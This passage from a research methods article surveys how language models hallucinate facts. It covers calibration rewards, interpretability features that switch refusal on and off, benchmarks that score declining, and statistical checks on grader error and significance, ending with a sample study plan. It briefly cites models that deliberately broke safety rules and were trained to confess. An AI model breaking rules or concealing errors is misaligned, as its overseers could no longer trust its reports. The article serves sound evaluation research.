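where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest at *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². So the model does best when it picks its most probable answer and reports its confidence honestly. Models trained this way became better calibrated without losing accuracy, whereas an ordinary reward for correctness made calibration worse.

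This is good evidence that the reward can cause overconfidence. But the models stated a number instead of declining, so the experiment doesn't measure how many false answers the ordinary reward adds. The fine-tuning experiment with "I don't know" labels comes closer to measuring that because it changed how often a model declined, but it did so by changing the training answers, not the score.

### A familiar name

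A model can decline at the right moment only if it has some internal sign that it lacks the fact. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for such a sign in Google's Gemma 2 models in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers call these components features, and many respond to a recognisable kind of text. Ferrando and colleagues sorted the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs by whether the model could state facts about them. Some features were active mainly on the known names and others mainly on the unknown ones.

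They then changed the chat model's activations. Strengthening an unknown-name feature made the model refuse to answer questions about people it knew. Strengthening a known-name feature made it invent facts about people it would otherwise have refused to discuss. The researchers had found these features in the base model, so the later training that taught the model to refuse probably built on a distinction the base model already made.

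Anthropic's researchers described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The model says that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but declines to name a sport for the unknown Michael Batkin. In their account, features that lead to a refusal are active by default when a user asks a question, and features that respond to known names suppress them. When the researchers switched on these known-name features during the question about Batkin, the model replied that he plays chess.

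They also describe an error the model made without any intervention. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. They suggest that his familiar name switched off the refusal even though the model could not recall his papers.

The interventions show that changing these features can turn a refusal into a false answer, or an answer into a refusal, while the question and the weights stay the same. Ferrando and colleagues got opposite effects from two kinds of feature, so a general disturbance of the model is an unlikely explanation. But the interventions may push features to strengths they never reach on their own. They also don't measure how many everyday hallucinations occur because a model wrongly treats something as familiar. The Karpathy case is a single error, and this is one plausible explanation for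 it.

A direct test would start with false answers that a model gives on its own. Researchers could lower the known-name features to their usual level for unfamiliar names, then count how many false answers become refusals and how many correct answers are lost. As a control, they could change random features by the same amount. The explanation also predicts that when a model lacks a fact about a person, it is more likely to invent an answer if the person is famous than if the person is obscure. Cheang and colleagues found a similar pattern in sentence completions, where errors that relied on the subject were far more common for popular subjects, but they did not study refusals.

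Other evidence suggests that the signal is often weak or missing. Yona and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained to confess when they had deliberately broken safety rules did not learn to confess hallucinations. Yona and colleagues conclude that a model can't report errors it doesn't represent internally, but the signal may exist and the training may have failed to connect it to the confession. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), finds that some studies report that models can monitor their own thinking, while others report that their confidence judgements are still poor.

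### Scoring refusals

Some benchmarks now score refusals separately from wrong answers. AA-Omniscience, which the company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, asks 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its main index is

100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

which runs from −100 to 100. A model that declines everything scores 0. At the benchmark's release, only three of the tested models scored above zero, and the best reached 4.8.

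The SimpleQA results for the two small OpenAI models, with the questions alone, show how much depends on the measure:

| Measure | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: correct / all | 16% | 21% |
| Attempted accuracy: correct / answered | 43% | 21% |
| F1: harmonic mean of the two | 23% | 21% |
| Index: 100 × (correct − wrong) / all | −5 | −56 |
| Hallucination rate: wrong / (all − correct) | 25% | 97% |

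AA-Omniscience also reports the last of these, the hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of all those it didn't answer correctly. This can be far higher than the share of all answers that are false, though readers often confuse the two. By the figures above, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave wrong answers to 28% and 30% of the SimpleQA questions, but their hallucination rates are about 97% and 48%, because Gemini almost never declined to answer. The rate measures what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, so it is a poor guide to how often a user will get a false one.

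### Should a model answer and say how sure it is?

All these measures treat answering and declining as the only options. Yona and colleagues argue that this forces a bad choice. They think models have become more accurate mainly by storing more facts, and have improved less at telling what they know from what they don't.

Yona and colleagues base their argument on the difference between calibration and discrimination. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone pick out the errors. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUC (a measure of discrimination) of 0.71, which is typical of published results. To reduce its error rate to 5% by declining to answer, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUC of 0.85 it still had to withhold about 28%, and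 the loss became negligible only from an AUC of about 0.95.

These figures come from a simulation, and the share of correct answers lost depends on the model and the target. On SimpleQA, the agreement check removed about two-thirds of Gemini 3 Pro's errors and a seventh of its correct answers. The model still answered 9% of the questions wrong, and removing those errors would probably mean losing more correct answers.

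Yona and colleagues propose *faithful uncertainty*, meaning that a model's wording should match how consistently it would give the same answer. A model that nearly always names Punta Gorda as the capital can state that flatly. One that names Punta Gorda six times in ten and Belmopan otherwise should say that it thinks the capital is Punta Gorda but isn't sure. If a model has 100 answers that are each 60% likely to be right, declining to give any of them withholds about 60 correct answers, while hedging gives the user all 100 with a warning. They argue that training for this should be easier than training for truth, because the wording only has to match the model's own internal state. They add that models with search tools still need it, since they must decide when to search and whether to rely on what they find.

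The proposal doesn't make the weak signal any stronger. If a model's confidence separates right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.71, its hedges will separate them no better, and the user has to judge whether a hedged answer is right, which the model could not do reliably. This is an improvement for users who can check a date, but for others a hedged error may do as much harm as before, even though Yona and colleagues no longer count it as a hallucination.

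Wording that accurately reflects a model's confidence does not prevent confident errors. Yona and colleagues call these errors honest mistakes and say that only more knowledge can fix them. But Simhi and colleagues found that models made some confident errors about facts they stated correctly under another prompt, so more knowledge would not fix those errors.

Yona and colleagues answer several objections, including that users prefer decisive answers. Their reply is that a model can flag a single doubtful date or line of code without hedging everything, which is sensible, but they don't test this with users. Another objection is that models may contain a better signal of truth than anyone has yet extracted, as the work on hidden knowledge suggests. Yona and colleagues doubt that such a signal covers the whole range of rare facts. But a partial signal would still be useful, since in their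 own simulation a rise in AUC from 0.71 to 0.85 nearly halves the loss from declining to answer.

Training a model to express its own uncertainty would be hard. Fine-tuning examples are fixed, but what the model knows changes as it trains, so an example that teaches it to express doubt may concern a fact it has since learned. The model could also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a name is rare, instead of drawing on its uncertainty. Researchers could check for this by asking only about rare names and comparing how often the model hedges on questions it answers the same way every time and on questions where its answers vary. If it hedges equally often on both, its hedging does not reflect its uncertainty.

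## How can such an experiment mislead, and which checks protect it?

An experiment on factual errors can go wrong at several stages. The answer recorded as correct may be false, the grader may misjudge the model's reply, and the researchers may mistake noise for an effect or claim more than they measured.

### Wrong gold answers

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, describe how OpenAI built SimpleQA. One person wrote each question and answer from a web page, a second person answered it independently, and the researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched. A third person then answered 1,000 of the 4,326 questions. An automatic grader marked 56 of those answers wrong, and the researchers traced 28 of them to faults in the questions. One faulty question concerned John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, which had appeared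 at the same exhibition in two different years. The researchers estimated that about 3% of the benchmark's questions were faulty.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the SimpleQA set to 1,000 questions and measured how each step changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score, which combines overall accuracy with accuracy on attempted questions.

| Step | Questions left | F1 |
|---|---|---|
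| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source and drop near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Drop questions whose source websites restrict AI developers' use of them | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and answer types | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Drop or correct questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Give numerical answers an accepted range | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Drop questions that all leading models got right | 1,000 | 55.6 |

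Most of the deleted questions had no known error. Many were repetitive, such as 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Only 145 were deleted because their sources conflicted, but these made up 12% of the 1,218 questions remaining at that stage. That is four times the original estimate.

One likely reason is that Haas and colleagues had preferred questions that three leading models all got wrong. A faulty gold answer makes a good model look wrong, so choosing hard questions also selects faulty ones. Suppose 3% of questions are faulty, and the models fail all of those but only 40% of the sound ones. Then about 7% of the failed questions are faulty. The same happens in any experiment that examines only a model's errors. Researchers should therefore recheck the gold answers behind those errors. They should also recheck a sample of the answers marked correct, because correcting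 the errors alone can only raise the score.

Choosing questions by difficulty can also distort comparisons between models. GPT-4o, one of the three models used to pick hard questions, scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the old one. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which are from the same family as the second, scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower. But the third was an earlier Gemini model, and the Gemini 2.5 models' scores changed little, so the selection may not explain all of these drops. It is safer to choose questions without looking at how the compared models, or others in their families, answer them.

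### Mistakes by the grader

Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers, 100 each graded correct, incorrect and not attempted, and disagreed with only two of the grades. But the same kind of grader rejected 56 of the third person's answers, and 15 of those were right. People answered most questions correctly, so even with a grader that rarely rejects a right answer, a noticeable share of the rejections were false.

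Haas and colleagues looked for weak spots in the grading by grading each answer ten times at a high temperature and reading the answers whose grades disagreed most. One problem was numerical answers. The number of UN Volunteers in 2019 is recorded as 8,282, and the old grader rejected 8,333. The new gold answer accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. They also told the grader to ignore extra information and to give no credit for a list of guesses. They used a version of GPT-4.1 identified by its date so that others could repeat the grading.

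If people label a sample of the answers, researchers can also correct the score itself. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the formula

true accuracy ≈ (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where p is the measured accuracy, q₁ is the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Suppose q₁ is 0.98 and q₀ is 0.97. A measured accuracy of 80% on famous facts becomes 81%, but a measured 5% on obscure facts becomes (0.05 − 0.03)/0.95, or 2%. More than half of the apparent knowledge of obscure facts came from the grader. The corrected figure needs a wider error margin too, because q₀ and q₁ are themselves estimates. With a poor grader (q₁ = 0.9, q₀ = 0.7) and a measured accuracy of 30%, Lee and colleagues need about 200 labelled answers to get a 95% interval narrower than ten points, however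 many questions the model answers.

The correction can fail when researchers compare two models or prompts. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that using the same q₀ and q₁ for both models can leave the worse one looking better, and gives a case from real data. The formula subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same number, so it can stretch the difference between them but never reverse it, even when the uncorrected scores rank the worse model higher.

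Suppose condition A answers 32% of questions correctly and condition B 30%, but B's answers are longer and more persuasive. The grader accepts every correct answer, but also 2% of A's wrong answers and 10% of B's. The measured scores are therefore 33.4% for A and 37.0% for B. Correcting both scores with the average error rate of 6% gives 29.1% and 33.0%, which widens B's false lead. To avoid this, people should label a sample of answers from each condition without knowing which condition each answer came from.

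Grading the same answers with a second method can show that a whole line of results depends on the first. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) did this for methods that detect hallucinations. Earlier work had often counted an answer as false if its ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with the gold answer, was too low. The 2025 study kept the detectors but replaced ROUGE with GPT-4o mini, which agreed much better with people on 200 answers (0.72 against 0.14 on the paper's agreement measure). For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the AUC of a detector based on the probability of the answer's tokens fell from 0.852 to 0.584, where 0.5 is chance.

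The paper reports a drop of 45.9%, but this is calculated relative to the lower figure. The drop is 31% of the original result. Most of the apparent success disappeared, which makes this close to a failed replication. Answer length probably explains part of the drop. Long answers get lower ROUGE scores even when they are right, so a detector that responds to length can predict the ROUGE score without detecting falsehood.

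### Right answers at another level of detail

A true answer may be marked wrong because it is less specific than the gold answer, such as "1958" when the gold answer is a full date. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, added less specific answers to about 12,000 EntityQuestions items. For the birthplace of Fiona Lewis, they accepted Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex or England, and recorded which one the model gave.

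With ordinary decoding, accepting the broader answers raised accuracy by only about five points, because the models usually gave specific answers even when those answers were wrong. When asked for the economist Mark Bils's date of birth, ChatGPT gave three different dates, all in 1958, the correct year. The researchers therefore sampled several answers and had a model state what they had in common, which in this case was "1958". With this method, accepting broader answers raised accuracy by nearly 20 points, and accuracy no longer fell as the subjects became more obscure, as it had with ordinary decoding.

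The researchers infer that models know obscure subjects in less detail rather than not at all. That may be right, but they acknowledge that broad answers are also easier to guess from a name. Their accepted answers to "Who is August von Hayek's child?" include "an economist". Researchers could test this fairly by reporting accuracy separately for each level of detail and comparing it with guesses about invented people. They should also decide which level counts before they see any answers.

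### Is the difference more than noise?

Once the grades are reliable, a difference between two conditions can still be due to the choice of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all those the researchers could have asked. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary from one such sample to another. For an accuracy p on n questions, it is

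SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and the 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

Suppose a model answers the same 1,000 questions under two prompts:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 260 | 60 |
| **A wrong** | 40 | 640 |

A scores 32% and B 30%. If we treat the scores as coming from separate sets of questions, their standard errors are 1.48 and 1.45 points, and the standard error of the difference is √(1.48² + 1.45²) = 2.07 points. Dividing the two-point difference by 2.07 gives z = 0.97. A difference usually counts as statistically significant if z exceeds 1.96, so this one would not count.

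But the questions were the same, and a hard question is hard under both prompts. A paired test removes this shared difficulty by looking only at the 100 questions on which the prompts differ. If the prompts were equally good, we would expect about 50 to favour each, with a standard deviation of 5. Here 60 favour A, so

z = (60 − 40)/√(60 + 40) = 2.0

The same data now barely pass the threshold, but an exact calculation, without the normal approximation, gives a 5.7% chance of a split at least this uneven. The 95% interval for A's advantage runs from about 0 to 4 points. A careful paper would report that interval and not just call the result significant.

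Pairing usually makes an estimate more precise, but related questions can make it look more precise than it is. If a test contains 119 questions about Colombian municipalities, a model trained on one good list of founding dates may get many of them right, so they provide less information than 119 unrelated questions. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how strongly scores within a group vary together. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Miller thinks the error margins for reading tests in the report on Meta's Llama 3 were probably too narrow for this reason.

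A researcher who asks 500 questions 20 times each still has only 500 independent questions. Averaging the 20 grades for each question reduces the noise from sampling answers, but not the noise from the choice of questions. Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for averaging because it changes the behaviour under study and can bias the score.

Noise also produces false discoveries when researchers make many comparisons. If none of 20 independent comparisons has a real effect, the chance that at least one passes the 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 must pass 0.25%, which requires a z of about 3.0. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It tests the strongest result at 5%/20, the next at 5%/19, then 5%/18, and so on, stopping at the first result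 that fails.

Our example with z = 2.0 would fail even if it were one of only two comparisons. Chance is a less likely explanation for the differences between probes and output probabilities in *Inside-Out*, because all 12 were significant and chance alone would produce fewer than one significant difference on average. The count of comparisons has to include every model, prompt and measure the researchers tried, even those they left out of the paper.

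### Does the score measure what the claim is about?

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, which is how well a score supports claims about the ability it is supposed to measure. About 78% of the benchmarks defined that ability, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence that the test was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. These percentages are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two people read (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement).

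*PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's hallucination rate as 100 minus its score, and its tasks include following instructions about length and punctuation. A true reply that uses a forbidden comma therefore raises the hallucination rate. AA-Omniscience uses the same name for a different quantity, so comparing the two rates would be meaningless.

Researchers can check a measure by seeing what it correlates with. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), tests of the same ability should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). In *PRISM*, models' ranking on false or outdated knowledge correlated most strongly with their ranking on reasoning and less with their ranking on missing knowledge. Either the two knowledge tests measure different things or some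 general ability affects the results more than knowledge does. Bean and colleagues recommend directly measuring other abilities that could affect the score. For instance, researchers testing recall could give the model a passage containing the answer and see whether it still fails to reply in the required format.

### How far does the result extend?

Many of the experiments on factual errors test only one or two models, on English questions with answers a few words long. The retest of hallucination detectors shows the risk of using a single model. When the grader changed, the probability-based detector's average AUC over three datasets fell by 17 points with Mistral but rose by one point with Llama-3.1-8B. A study of only one of these models would have led to a different conclusion depending on which it used.

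Language is harder to vary on its own. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) tests more than 40 models on short factual questions in Chinese. Comparing its scores with those on the English SimpleQA would not isolate the effect of language, because the questions differ too. To measure that effect, researchers need to ask about the same facts in both languages.

Results for short answers may not extend to longer texts. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models for the same facts both separately and within longer requests. A model could give Einstein's birth date when asked for it alone, yet get it wrong when writing about his life. Accuracy depended on where the fact appeared in the answer, and correct answers tended to follow one another, as did incorrect ones. A study of one-word answers should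 therefore limit its claims to such answers or test longer ones too.

Repeating an experiment exactly on a closed model can give different results, because the developer may change the model or its hidden instructions without saying so. Researchers can request a dated version, record the date and settings, and save every reply. They can also ask a fixed set of questions at the start and end of the experiment to see whether the answers have changed. If they also run the main comparison on an open model, others can repeat it there after the closed model is no longer available.

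### An illustrative plan

The following example plan would test whether models invent answers more often about obscure people than about famous ones when the relation is the same. Its numbers are assumptions.

Models know fewer facts about obscure people, but they may also decline more questions about them, so it is unclear whether they give more false answers about obscure people or famous ones. If a familiar name can stop a model from declining, as the work on Gemma and Claude suggests, models could even make up more answers about famous people when they don't know the fact. The hypothesis is that the share of false answers is at least five percentage points higher for obscure people.

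Every question asks where a person was born, and the people are matched in pairs. Both people in a pair have the same birthplace, occupation, nationality and decade of birth, for example two French footballers born in Lyon in the 1980s. One has a Wikipedia page with more than 10,000 views a month, and the other has a page with fewer than 100. A model that answers "Lyon" for every French footballer gets both questions right, so this guess doesn't favour the better-known person. Each question also gives the person's occupation and year of birth, to distinguish them from others with the same name.

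Both pages must state the birthplace, and a second, independent source must confirm it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) similarly requires Wikipedia to support each answer, so that the fact was probably in the models' training data. The researchers remove doubtful pairs before testing any model, because an error in an obscure person's record could make a correct answer look like an invention.

*Outcome measures.* Two models from different developers, one open and one closed with a dated version, answer each question once without search. The prompt allows "I don't know" and states that a wrong answer loses a point. The grader marks each response as correct, false, declined, openly uncertain, or true but too broad, such as "France". The main measure is the share of all questions that get a false answer without a warning.

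That measure reflects both missing knowledge and willingness to guess. A second measure therefore includes only pairs for which the model never gave either birthplace in a separate SliCK test. Few famous people will meet this condition, so the plan treats the result as exploratory.

*Controls.* Three checks address the main rival explanations:

- The model answers again with a sentence that states the birthplace. If it still makes more errors about obscure people, unusual names or faulty grading may explain the difference.
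- It also answers questions about invented people with similar names, occupations and years of birth. These show how often it guesses when there is no fact to recall, and how often a guess happens to match the birthplace of the real pair.
- For each model, people label 100 answers about famous subjects and 100 about obscure ones without seeing the page views. The researchers correct each group's score separately.

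*Sample size.* Testing two models lowers the threshold for each to 2.5%, which requires z = 2.24. An 80% chance of detecting a true five-point difference adds 0.84. Suppose that in 40% of pairs the model gives a false answer about only one of the two people. Following Miller's sample-size formula, the number of pairs needed is

n = (2.24 + 0.84)² × (0.40 − 0.05²)/0.05² ≈ 1,510

The plan uses 1,600 pairs. The researchers check the 40% figure in a pilot with 100 other pairs and increase the sample if the pilot's figure is too low. They use each person once, take at most three pairs from any town, and cluster the standard errors by town.

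With 1,600 pairs, the interval for each model extends about 3.5 points either side of the measured difference. If the models gave false answers one point more often for obscure people, the interval would run from −2.5 to 4.5, which excludes the predicted five points. An upper end below five in both models would refute the hypothesis. A measured difference of three points would be inconclusive, because the interval would include both zero and five. A difference of eight points would put the whole interval above zero, but the hypothesis would still fail if the difference persisted when the prompt included the birthplace.
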